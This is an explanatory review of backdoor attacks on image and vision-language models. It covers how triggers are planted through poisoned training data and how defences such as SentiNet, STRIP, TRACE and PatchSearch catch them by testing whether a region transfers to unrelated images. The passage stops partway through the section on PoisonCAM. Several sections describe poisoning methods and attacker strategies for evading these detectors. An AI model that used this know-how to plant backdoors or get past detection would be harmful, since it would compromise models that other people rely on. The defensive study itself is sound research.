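# Why backdoor triggers transfer to unrelated images while genuine image features do not: the evidence and its limits

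## What a backdoor trigger is and what it means for a region to transfer

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a particular signal, called the trigger, is present and behaves normally otherwise. In image recognition, the trigger is often a visible pattern, such as a sticker or a small coloured square. The first published attacks of this kind date from 2017. Within about a year, a second group had built a detector based on the finding that a trigger cut out of one picture and pasted onto an unrelated one usually makes the model give the attacker's answer for the second picture too. This usually does not happen with an ordinary piece of a photograph, such as a dog's ear or a patch of grass. Several detection methods now use this difference.

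### Classifiers and poisoned training data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called the model's confidence. A model can be 99% confident and wrong, because confidence depends only on how far the top score is above the others.

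Training adjusts a network's weights on a large collection of labelled pictures until the network's answers come close to the labels, so anyone who can alter the pictures or the labels can alter the trained network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

Suppose an attacker stamps a small red square on 1% of the training images and relabels all of them "dog", whatever they show. In a set of 50,000, that makes 500 pictures of ships, cats and lorries that share only the square and the label. The model learns to associate the two. It still labels a photograph of a horse "horse", but labels the same photograph "dog" when a red square is added. The example of the horse and the square comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which also measured how well such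 attacks work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. With 5% of the training set poisoned, one model scored 86% on clean pictures and 11% on the same pictures with the trigger added. A ten-class model would score roughly 11% by giving the same answer to everything, because a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. Results varied more at lower poisoning rates. Two attacks that poisoned 1.5% of the images and changed their labels left accuracies of 20% and 50% on triggered pictures.

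The attack is hard to notice because a backdoored network stays accurate on clean pictures. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, describes a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on held-back pictures. A backdoored network passes that check because none of those pictures contains the trigger. Attackers can also edit the weights of a finished model directly instead of poisoning its training data (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

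Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamping of a trigger as a formula:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Here x is the original picture, a grid of pixel values, and x' is the stamped one. The pattern δ and the mask m are grids of the same size. δ holds the trigger's colours, m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel, and values in between mix the two. For the red square, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. A mask of 0.2 everywhere would blend the pattern faintly into the whole picture. Tao and colleagues give an example of a patch trigger that covers about 48 × 48 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or 4.6% of its area.

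The same formula describes the pasting test. Let x be the unrelated picture, let δ be the picture from which the region comes (shifted, if the region is to land somewhere else), and let m trace the region's outline. Because the region needs an outline, the test suits triggers with a clear edge, such as a patch, a sticker, or the sunglasses that some attackers have used against face recognition. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes how attackers have since moved beyond fixed patches to patterns that they blend over the whole image, scatter across it, or compute separately for each picture. Many of these patterns have no single region to cut out and reuse.

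### Triggers, adversarial patches and natural features

A trigger owes its power to tampering. Before the attacker interfered with the model, the red square meant nothing to it.

An adversarial patch has a similar effect on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes a trained network and repeatedly adjusts the patch's pixels until the patch forces the answer the attacker wants. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes one printed as a sticker. The network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. Gu and colleagues note that adversarial inputs exploit bugs in non-malicious models, whereas their own attack introduces the fault.

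A natural feature is anything in ordinary pictures that a model can use as evidence for a class. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, and give "contains cat ears" as an example. "Contains a red square" also fits this definition, which is one reason for the dispute over whether transfer can define a trigger.

Tao and colleagues use the term "natural backdoor" for a weakness in a normally trained model that works like a planted backdoor. One fixed change to the picture makes the model assign most images to a wrong class, although people still see the original object. They report 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, most of them vision models. An adversarial patch that works on nearly every picture also fits this description. Natural and planted backdoors differ in the history of the model, which a defender cannot determine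 from the pattern alone.

### Measuring transfer

Take a region r from a source image, and let t be the class that the model gave to that image. Collect a set of unrelated pictures, the host images. Leave out every host that already belongs to class t, paste r onto each of the others, and run the model on the results. Then

transfer rate of r = (eligible hosts that the model now assigns to t) ÷ (all eligible hosts).

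A region transfers only if pasting it onto another image makes the model predict class t. If a piece of a dog photograph pasted onto a horse image makes the model predict "cat", the region has not transferred, because t here is "dog".

Leaving out host images of the target class matters more when there are few classes. In a ten-class set with equal numbers in each, where the target class is dogs, a region with no effect would still score about 10% if the dog images were kept in and the model still classified them as dogs. Abbasi and colleagues define the attack success rate, the attacker's measure, as the probability that the model gives the target label to a test image carrying the trigger, and their formula does not exclude images of the target class. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) does exclude them.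 Its test set has 50 images in each of 100 categories, and it divides by 4,950, the number outside the target category. With this exclusion, the attack success rate is the transfer rate of the true trigger. The defender, however, has only a cut-out that may or may not contain that trigger.

A second correction deals with covering. Anything pasted onto a picture hides what was underneath, and a big enough region will hide the horse. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, the first detection system built on the claim, therefore ran a second test on each suspect region, in which they replaced its content with a meaningless pattern such as random noise. That is the inert control. Their system recorded the model's confidence on the noise-covered hosts. For a plain comparison of rates, it is simpler to count how many of those hosts land in class t and to subtract:

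net transfer = transfer rate with the region − transfer rate with noise in the same area.

In an invented example, a defender has 100 host images and a suspect region from a picture that the model called "dog". Three hosts show dogs and are excluded, which leaves 97. With the region pasted on, the model labels 91 of the 97 "dog", a transfer rate of 94%. With noise pasted in the same place, it labels 2 of them "dog", or 2%. Net transfer is 92 percentage points, so covering part of the host explains almost none of the effect. If the model had labeled 85 hosts "dog" with the noise, the same 94% would have been almost useless as evidence. With only 97 hosts, the 94% is uncertain by about five points either way. That doesn't matter with a gap this wide, but it would matter a lot if the two rates were 12% and 6%.

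The control is also imperfect because noise and black squares can themselves shift a network's predictions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports that blacking out small squares of photographs pushed the predictions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant parts of the picture were removed first, and other fillings led to similar conclusions. One compact block of noise is a milder intervention than many scattered black squares. Still, if the suspected class were "crossword puzzle", the control could run high for reasons unrelated to covering the object, and subtracting it would then hide some real transfer. Trying two or three different fillings is an easy precaution.

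### Finding the region

Someone must first choose the region to cut out. Defenders commonly do this with Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a network's answers (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It produces a heat map of the picture for one class at a time. The late layers of a convolutional network contain many coarse grids, each of which records where in the picture a learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much it raises or lowers the raw score of the chosen class, adds the weighted grids together, and keeps only the places where the total is positive. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the cat and the map for "boxer" highlights the dog.

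For a horse with a red square on it, the map for "dog" should light up over the square. Tejankar and colleagues rely on the trigger standing out in this way, because it typically covers about 5% of the picture yet dominates the output. But the map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels across on a picture 224 pixels wide. A cut-out made from the map can therefore include some of the surroundings or miss an edge of the trigger.

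A bright area on the heat map is not evidence of an attack, since the dog's face also lights up in a clean photograph of a dog. Removing the area and checking whether the answer changes doesn't identify a trigger either, because, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note, removing content that the model properly relies on can also change the answer. Both procedures show that a region mattered in its original image. Pasting the region into an unrelated image tests whether it is enough by itself, with nothing else in the image to support the class. A trigger is supposed to pass this test and a natural region to fail it.

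### The claim in three parts

The first part of the claim is that triggers transfer, meaning that pasting a planted trigger onto unrelated images moves most of them to the target class. Universal triggers, which work on images of any class, transfer almost by construction, because an attacker who poisons images of every kind is training the model to respond this way. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes transfer part of the definition of a trigger, which it describes as a transformation that sends most clean inputs to the target class. But an attacker can also make a source-specific trigger, which works only on images of certain classes and so may not transfer to unrelated images.

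The second part of the claim is that natural regions do not transfer. Nothing guarantees this by construction. It is a generalisation about widely varied image content, so only measurements on ordinary regions, not on triggers, can support it. Chou and colleagues limit it to small regions and say only that it typically holds.

Detection then needs a third step, which is to infer from a high transfer rate that somebody planted a trigger. This does not follow from the first two, because a region that transfers may be neither a planted trigger nor ordinary image content. Adversarial patches also transfer, and Chou and colleagues count it as a success when their system flags one in a network that nobody had compromised. That is reasonable for a defender who wants to stop any attack, but it does not help one who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. Even in a backdoored model, the region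 that transfers need not be the attacker's pattern. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes alternative triggers, which are different transformations that activate the same backdoor.

The third step is even harder when triggers are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99% of triggers and 2% of natural regions score high enough to raise an alarm, and that one picture in a thousand carries a trigger. Among 100,000 pictures, the test catches 99 of the 100 triggers but also raises 1,998 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in twenty is a trigger, even though both halves of the claim largely hold.

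## Pasting a suspect region onto other images at test time

SentiNet (Chou and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) inspects images one at a time as they reach a classifier already in use. It is designed for a defender who has a trained network and a set of clean images but has never seen an attack, and so cannot search for a known trigger. SentiNet instead finds the region of each image that drove the classifier's answer, then measures that region's effect on other images.

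### From a picture to a verdict

The face-recognition network in the experiments had altered weights that made it label any photograph with a small square in the corner as "A.J. Buckley". A Grad-CAM map for that label highlights the square but can also spread over the face. A cut-out containing a whole face, with or without the trigger, would change the network's output on almost any other portrait, so the defender needs to separate the face from the square.

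To find which other classes the picture could support, SentiNet divides it into segments with selective search, a standard algorithm that follows patterns and edges, and runs the network on each segment separately. It discards the segments that the network assigns to the same class as the whole picture, then keeps the two most confident of the remaining classes. Chou and colleagues chose two because a picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains about 1.5 classes on average.

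It then computes a Grad-CAM map for the original answer and one for each of the two extra classes. For a class c, the map is

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Here A_k is the k-th grid in the network's last pooling layer, y_c is the raw score for class c, and the weight α_k is the rate at which y_c changes with the grid's values, averaged over all Z positions. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. SentiNet turns the map into a binary mask with a threshold at 15% of the map's maximum. Because this threshold is low, the mask tends to include some surrounding areas with low map values.

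Next, SentiNet subtracts the masks of the extra classes from the mask of the original answer. If the mask for another person's class also covers the face, the subtraction removes the face and leaves the square. SentiNet also keeps the full mask as a candidate, so one picture can yield three candidate regions.

SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean images at the coordinates it had in the source image, which matters for triggers that work in only one place. It counts how many of the resulting images the network assigns to the region's class. Then it runs the inert control, which pastes noise instead of the candidate, and records the network's average confidence on those images.

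The test needs both numbers. A large region can change the network's prediction on many hosts merely by covering them, and the noise reveals this because the network's confidence falls when most of the host is hidden. High confidence under noise is not enough to identify a trigger, since any small region leaves the host recognisable. As an invented example, suppose a dog's ear changes the prediction on 3 of 100 hosts, with an average confidence of 0.90 under noise, while half a lawn changes it on 60, with a confidence of 0.35. A trigger the size of the ear might change it on 95, with a confidence of 0.90, making it the only one of the three to score high on both measures.

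This control is looser than subtracting one transfer rate from another. It averages the network's confidence in its top class, so a network that confidently misclassified the noise-covered hosts would still score high. The published algorithm also keeps hosts that already belonged to the region's class, which inflates the transfer rates of harmless regions when there are only a few road-sign classes.

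SentiNet first runs the whole procedure on clean images and plots each one as a point, with the number of host images whose prediction the pasted region changes on one axis and confidence under noise on the other. It fits a curve through the highest points in each interval along the first axis. It flags a new image if its point lies beyond the curve by more than a tolerance set from the clean points that fall outside it. Because the fit uses only clean images, a region counts as too influential when it has more influence than regions in the defender's clean images had. If none of those images contained an ordinary region that transfers, SentiNet will flag the first such region as an attack.

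### What SentiNet caught

Chou and colleagues tested the system on three networks from earlier work, two of which attackers had compromised. The detection rates include only attacks that changed the network's answer.

| Network and attack | Attacks that worked | Caught | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, trigger square | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 0.3% |
| Road signs, flower trigger | 134 of 145 | 114 (85.0%) | 13.1% |
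| ImageNet, adversarial patch | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, two patches at once | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed patch on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

For the face network, they stamped the square onto the bottom-right corner of 400 portraits, because its makers had designed it for that spot. Using a checkerboard instead of noise as the inert filling only increased the false alarms from one to two among 400 clean portraits.

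The road-sign network came from Gu and colleagues, who had poisoned its training data so that it would classify stop signs with a yellow flower on them as warning signs. The test used 145 cropped photographs of stop signs, with and without the flower. SentiNet missed 20 of the 134 attacks that fooled the network and wrongly flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attributed these errors to coarse heat maps. Grad-CAM drew its map from a layer with 12 × 12 cells in this network and 16 × 16 in the face network, so the cut-outs probably included irrelevant parts of the sign. That is plausible, but they did not check it, for instance by repeating the test with hand-drawn masks. A 12 × 12 grid isn't much coarser than a 16 × 16 one, and road signs differ from faces in other ways that could matter as much. Signs are uniform in shape and colour, and later work on object detectors suggests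 that clean stop signs behave rather like triggers.

The ImageNet experiments placed the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues at random positions, covering about a quarter of each picture. When a picture held two patches, the masks picked out both 97.4% of the time. For the physical test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The network classified all 610 clean frames correctly and misclassified all 541 patched ones. Detection errors on single frames were fairly common, but a majority vote over every ten frames would have accepted the whole clean video and rejected the whole patched one.

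SentiNet did better on the ImageNet network, which nobody had tampered with, than on the poisoned road-sign detector. An alarm is evidence that a region controls the network's output when pasted onto other images, but it doesn't show whether this effect came from poisoned data, edited weights or an optimised pattern.

The reported averages, 96.22% of attacks caught and 95.36% of clean inputs passed, are means over five sets of results that exclude the video. Two of the five are the same attack on the same face network with different inert fillings, so the averages count that attack twice. The evidence for backdoors comes from two networks, with a near-perfect result on one and a mediocre result on the other.

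Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt SentiNet to compare it with their own system. Their version caught 98.11% of toaster-patch attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 4%, much the same as the original. They then varied the number of pictures used to optimise each patch, since a patch built on more pictures should work on more new ones. For medium-sized patches in the bottom-right corner, SentiNet caught 81% of attacks when each patch was optimised on one picture, 99.5% with four pictures, and all of them with sixteen. For larger patches, the rates were 57%, 97.5% and almost 100%. This is good evidence that the test responds to transfer itself, because the patches differed mainly in how widely they worked. The test can therefore miss non-universal triggers. SentiNet flagged only 0.72% of 978 successful attacks that used eyeglass patterns,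 each made for one person.

Li and colleagues' own system, TaintRadar, covers the suspect region in the original image instead of pasting it onto others, then measures how far the original answer falls in the network's ranking of classes. It caught 73% of the eyeglass attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%.

Covering a region can fail to expose a weak trigger when the image also contains a strong one, a limitation Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge in their own removal-based method. Covering the weak trigger changes nothing because the strong one still determines the model's answer. Pasting avoids this problem because each region would be tested separately on a different image.

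An attacker who knows about SentiNet can try to keep the patch off the heat map. Chou and colleagues optimised patches to fool the network without showing up on the map, using 40 patches and 4,000 attacked pictures for each weighting of the two goals. With the best weighting, the patches did both about 10% of the time. An attacker who controls training could also teach the network to respond to the inert pattern, so the defender should choose that pattern after receiving the network.

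The method was also slow. Chou and colleagues reported a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly from segmentation. Li and colleagues measured 7.73 seconds on their own machine, compared with 0.08 seconds for TaintRadar.

### STRIP: blending the whole picture

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the entire incoming image with each of N clean ones, instead of searching for a suspect region, and runs the network on every blend. In the paper's opening example, a network reads handwritten digits, and a small square in the bottom-right corner makes it answer 7. Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produced widely varying answers, but with the square on the 8, the network answered 7 every time.

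The score is an average entropy:

H = (1/N) · Σ_n [−Σ_i p_i · log2(p_i)]

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to class i on the n-th blend. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out. A low H raises the alarm. Gao and colleagues present H as a measure of how much the predictions vary from blend to blend, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each blend and never compares the answers. A picture whose blends drew a hundred confident answers for a hundred different classes would also score near zero. The method works presumably because a blend of two ordinary pictures tends to leave a network unsure.

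As with SentiNet, the threshold comes from clean pictures only. The defender measures their entropies, assumes they are normally distributed, and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of clean pictures would fall below it. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures per case, using 100 blends per picture. At a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 with either of two triggers, and none on a set of traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger, although the paper's text gives a figure below 1% for every case.

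Blending also detects triggers that have no outline to cut around. It missed an almost invisible trigger, at 90% transparency, only 0.10% of the time with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It never missed a cartoon figure blended over the entire picture, a trigger far too large for SentiNet, but the gap was small. The highest entropy among triggered pictures was 0.0024, and the lowest among clean ones was 0.0035.

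STRIP needs only the network's output probabilities, whereas Grad-CAM needs its gradients. It also takes little computation. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and checking a picture took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for classifying it. However, an alarm does not show which part of the picture was responsible. STRIP also has no counterpart to the noise test, so it cannot distinguish a triggered picture from a clean one whose subject is bold enough to survive blending. Like SentiNet, it assumes that the trigger works on pictures of any class.

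### Object detectors

Both methods were developed when most of this research concerned small classifiers. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives every box a class and a confidence. A trigger can make the detector draw a box where there is no object, give a box the wrong class, or miss a real object.

*BadDet* (2022) adapted STRIP to the object detector Faster R-CNN by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in an image. At a 5% false alarm rate, this version missed at least 30% of the poisoned images under each of four kinds of attack. Averaging may be partly responsible, since one trigger among many ordinary boxes barely changes the mean. The paper's own method, Detector Cleanse, blends clean objects into each box separately and flags unusually low entropy. It also flags unusually high entropy, because a trigger that suppresses an object makes the detector's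 prediction for that box uncertain.

One setting of Detector Cleanse reached 91.0% accuracy on 500 clean pictures and 500 poisoned pictures with phantom objects, with 4.1% missed attacks and 4.9% false alarms. These figures add up to 100%, so the error rates seem to be shares of all 1,000 pictures. That would put the miss rate among poisoned pictures at about 8%, still well below STRIP's.

TRACE, introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, is closer to the pasting test. They cut objects out of their pictures, placed them on ten different backgrounds, and recorded the confidence of three detectors, including a transformer called DETR. The detectors' confidence in ordinary objects varied with the background, while their confidence in a trigger they had learned to label "person" hardly changed. Cutting out every object is slow,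 so TRACE itself blends many backgrounds faintly into the whole picture and looks for boxes whose confidence varies too little.

Detections of clean stop signs also varied too little across backgrounds to distinguish them from triggers. Zhang and colleagues call such signs "natural backdoor objects", meaning ordinary objects with a standard shape and colour that a detector recognises in almost any context. (Tao and colleagues use a similar phrase for a pattern that forces wrong answers.) To avoid false alarms, TRACE compares each stable object with reference pictures of the class the detector gave it, and does not flag the object if they look alike. This clears a real stop sign but not a patch labelled "person". Stability across backgrounds was therefore not enough to identify a trigger, and the method also had to check whether the label fitted the object. This may also help explain SentiNet's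 false alarms on road signs, because all the clean pictures in that experiment were stop signs.

TRACE also uses the stop sign's stability to find triggers that make a detector miss objects. It pastes a clean stop sign at many points in the image. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near a hidden trigger and recovers when the sign covers the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a defence scores a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TRACE averaged about 0.90 over seven attacks and several combinations of object detector and dataset, and 0.82 on DETR with everyday photographs. STRIP's averages were between about 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance. This fits a more general remark by Abbasi and colleagues that many classifier defences degrade or fail on object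 detectors without adaptation.

An attacker can make TRACE less effective by training against it. Under the strongest such training, TRACE's AUROC for the phantom-object attack fell to 0.62, while the trigger still worked 73% of the time, compared with 97.5% under the weakest training. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the drop in the trigger's success rate, but many attackers would accept that drop to be harder to detect.

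### Vision transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small tiles and combines information from them through attention heads, each of which weights every tile. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests five existing detectors on such networks. Two examine the network's internal representation of the picture. The other three check whether the predicted label stays the same when the picture is corrupted, its pixel values are rescaled or its tiles are manipulated. Across three attacks with patch triggers, these three label-based methods caught between 55% and 99% of triggered pictures but also flagged between 18% and 65% of clean ones. None of the five detectors pastes a region onto another picture, and *DetectViT* tests neither SentiNet nor STRIP, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer in transformers. They suggest that a stable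 label is a poor sign of a trigger in these networks.

Huang and colleagues' own method, DetectViT, uses the attention weights. On a clean picture, different heads concentrate on different tiles, while a conspicuous patch trigger makes nearly all of them concentrate on the same spot. DetectViT averages the similarity between pairs of heads in each layer and takes the highest layer average as its score. A second score, for faint triggers spread over the whole picture, measures how unevenly the heads concentrate. With thresholds set on 128 unrelated clean pictures, the method flagged every triggered picture and 0.17% of clean ones in an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the weakest of its four main results, it flagged 90.8% of triggered pictures and 5.9% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues expect the scores to respond to adversarial examples too, so an alarm from DetectViT,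 like one from SentiNet, doesn't establish tampering.

A vision-language model answers in free text, so a pasting test has no fixed list of classes to count. Huang and colleagues therefore treat label-based methods as inapplicable to captions, but blending can still work. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP, which blends the input with other images, on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. It separated six earlier attacks from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 when the defender knew the attacker's target text, and 0.79 to 1.00 otherwise. Other recent work has moved from pixels to the model's attention. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes one such defence, CleanSight, which needs no extra training. Such methods need access to the model's internals,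 and they do not test whether a region would have the same effect in another picture.

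## Finding triggers in a training set by the same test

Tejankar and colleagues used the pasting test in a method called PatchSearch, which looks for poisoned images in a training set so that the defender can delete them and train again. PatchSearch needs no class labels and, unlike SentiNet, no trusted images.

PatchSearch is designed for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled pictures. The network solves a task made from the pictures, such as recognising that two altered copies come from the same photograph, and learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers called its representation. A small classifier later learns from these representations, using a few labelled examples.

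The unlabelled pictures often come from the web. One such collection, LAION, contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and text (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). Nobody can look through that many pictures, and *Backdoor SSL*, the 2022 paper in which Saha and colleagues introduced the attack, gives this as a reason why backdoors are more practical in self-supervised learning than in supervised learning. There are no labels to change, so the attacker pastes the trigger onto pictures of one category, such as rottweilers. The network learns to represent the trigger much as it represents a rottweiler. A classifier built on that network then labels a photograph of a laptop "rottweiler" when it contains the trigger.

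### How PatchSearch scores a picture

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, including the poisoned pictures. The k-means algorithm then sorts the network's representations of the pictures into 1,000 clusters. Poisoned pictures tend to land close together because they share the trigger.

Unlabelled data have no classes for Grad-CAM to map, so PatchSearch uses the cluster centres instead:

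y_c(x) = f(x)·μ_c / (‖f(x)‖ ‖μ_c‖)

Here f(x) is the representation of picture x, μ_c is the centre of cluster c, and y_c is the cosine similarity between them, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Grad-CAM maps the parts of the picture that raise its similarity to its own cluster's centre. PatchSearch cuts out the w × w window with the highest values on this map. The default w is 60 pixels, which covers about 7% of the picture's area. A poor choice of w can make the search fail.

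PatchSearch then pastes this patch onto 1,000 host images. It uses the few images nearest the centre of each cluster as hosts, because typical members should be the hardest to move out of their cluster. The hosts come from the suspect data, so some may be poisoned. A picture's poison score is the number of hosts that its patch moves into that picture's cluster. This is essentially a transfer rate multiplied by 1,000, with clusters in place of classes.

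PatchSearch has no inert control. This probably matters less than it would in SentiNet, because the patch covers only 7% of each host image, and covering alone would raise the score only if it moved hosts into one particular cluster out of 1,000.

Scoring every picture would be wasteful when only one in 200 is poisoned. PatchSearch therefore scores two random pictures from each cluster, gives the cluster the higher of the two scores, and discards the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters. It repeats this with the remaining clusters until none are left. The rounds cover 2,000 pictures, then 1,500, then 1,125 and so on, which adds up to about 8,000, or 6% of the training set.

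In its last step, PatchSearch takes the patches from the 20 top-ranked images and pastes them at random places onto training images. It then trains a small classifier to tell these images from untouched ones. Because some of the untouched images are poisoned, the training leaves out the highest-scoring tenth and stops early. PatchSearch trains five such classifiers, averages their outputs for each image in the training set, and deletes every image they flag. The classifiers detect images that contain something resembling the 20 patches, so this step no longer tests transfer.

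### What it found

Tejankar and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training pictures in 100 categories. They poisoned about 650 pictures, half of the target category, by adding a 50 × 50 pixel trigger that covered about 5% of each picture. The results are averages over ten pairs of target category and trigger. BYOL and the versions of MoCo are self-supervised training methods, ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

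| Training method and network | Poisoned pictures | True poisons in top 20 | Final recall | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | 1.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 59.5% |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 52.5% | not reported | not reported |

Recall is the share of poisoned pictures that the method deleted, and precision is the share of deleted pictures that were poisoned. A precision of about one half sounds poor, but at the lower poisoning rate it cost only some 500 to 900 clean pictures, less than 1% of the set. Retraining on what remained cut the attack success rate from 42.0% to 0.7% for BYOL and from 34.5% to 0.8% for the transformer, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. (Training with crops from other pictures pasted in brought the transformer's rate down to 4.9%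 without any search.)

PatchSearch also worked when the attacker targeted a category that was not in ImageNet-100. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned pictures of a single dish, such as steak or panna cotta, to the training set. Across four dishes, PatchSearch averaged 99.7% recall and 54.8% precision.

The exception is MoCo-v2 with ResNet-18, where barely half of the top 20 were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack. On average, the trigger changed the classifier's answer on only 14.2% of pictures, though the rate varied widely by target and was 38% for "tabby cat" and 2% for "ambulance". If a network hardly responds to a trigger, pasting that trigger onto other images will not reveal it, however accurately the defender cuts it out.

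The remedy was to search the same data with the transformer, in which the backdoor was stronger, and then train the MoCo-v2 network on the cleaned set. This worked because the poison is in the data, while how well the trigger transfers depends on the network trained on that data. For the same reason, a network must train long enough before the test can find anything. With BYOL and "rottweiler" as the target, the trigger succeeded on 8% of pictures after 40 passes through the data and on 64% after 60.

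### What the errors show

Tejankar and colleagues also tested the ranking without the classifier, scoring every picture in the training set and sorting them by poison score. In some settings, catching most of the poisoned pictures this way meant very low precision, so many clean pictures must have outranked some poisoned ones. This could have happened because the clean pictures' patches transferred well, or because Grad-CAM missed the trigger in the poisoned pictures and cut out something harmless. The published curves don't distinguish between these causes.

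Transfer had to identify only about 20 of the 650 pictures, and the classifier found the rest by their appearance. This is a sensible approach because a trigger looks much the same in every picture. However, the 98% recall therefore doesn't measure how reliably triggers transfer, and the headline figures depend more on how recognisable the trigger is.

Another weakness is that PatchSearch deletes pictures even when nobody has poisoned the training set. In a test on clean data, it deleted about 6,000 pictures, or 5% of the set. The method has no minimum score, so it always takes the 20 top-ranked patches and trains a classifier to recognise them. In a clean set, these are the ordinary patches that transfer best. It deleted several times more pictures than in the poisoned sets, presumably because 20 unrelated natural patches resemble many more pictures than 20 copies of one trigger do. Accuracy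 on pictures carrying the trigger fell only slightly, from 64.6% to 63.2%. But the deletions don't show that an attack took place, so a defender would have to inspect the top-ranked patches or their scores.

The number of hosts matters more for some targets than for others. With the transformer and 0.5% poisoning, Tejankar and colleagues varied it for two targets and recorded the share of true poisons in the top 20:

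| Target | 10 hosts | 32 hosts | 100 hosts | 316 hosts | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 5% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Rottweiler | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the method is not very sensitive to the number of hosts, which is fair for 316 hosts or more. Below that, the difference between the targets probably reflects how strongly each trigger worked. In a later repetition of the attack with the same kind of network, the rottweiler trigger succeeded on 63.9% of pictures and the ambulance trigger on 9.6%. A patch that moves one host in ten on average has about a 35% chance of moving none out of ten. With 316 hosts, it would move about 32, give or take five, enough to stand out from patches that move almost none. Ten hosts also allow only eleven possible scores for 8,000 pictures, so many clean pictures will tie with poisoned ones.

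Using more hosts did not raise the ambulance result above 80%. It rose to 95% when PatchSearch sampled four pictures per cluster instead of two, and to 100% when it sampled eight. Some of the transfer test's apparent failures therefore occurred because PatchSearch had tested too few poisoned pictures.

### PoisonCAM: finding the patch by masking

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, attribute PatchSearch's errors to Grad-CAM. Their method, PoisonCAM, keeps PatchSearch's clusters, pasting test and final classifier but replaces the Grad-CAM heat map.

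PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of each picture it examines and blacks out a randomly placed 60 × 60 window in each. Most copies stay in the same cluster, because most windows miss the trigger. A window that hides the trigger should send the picture back to the cluster where its real content belongs. Each mask j gets a score a_j, which is 1 if the cluster changes. If the cluster does not change, a_j is the copy's distance from the cluster centre, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The map is then a weighted average,

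A = (Σ_j m_j · a_j) / (Σ_j m_j)

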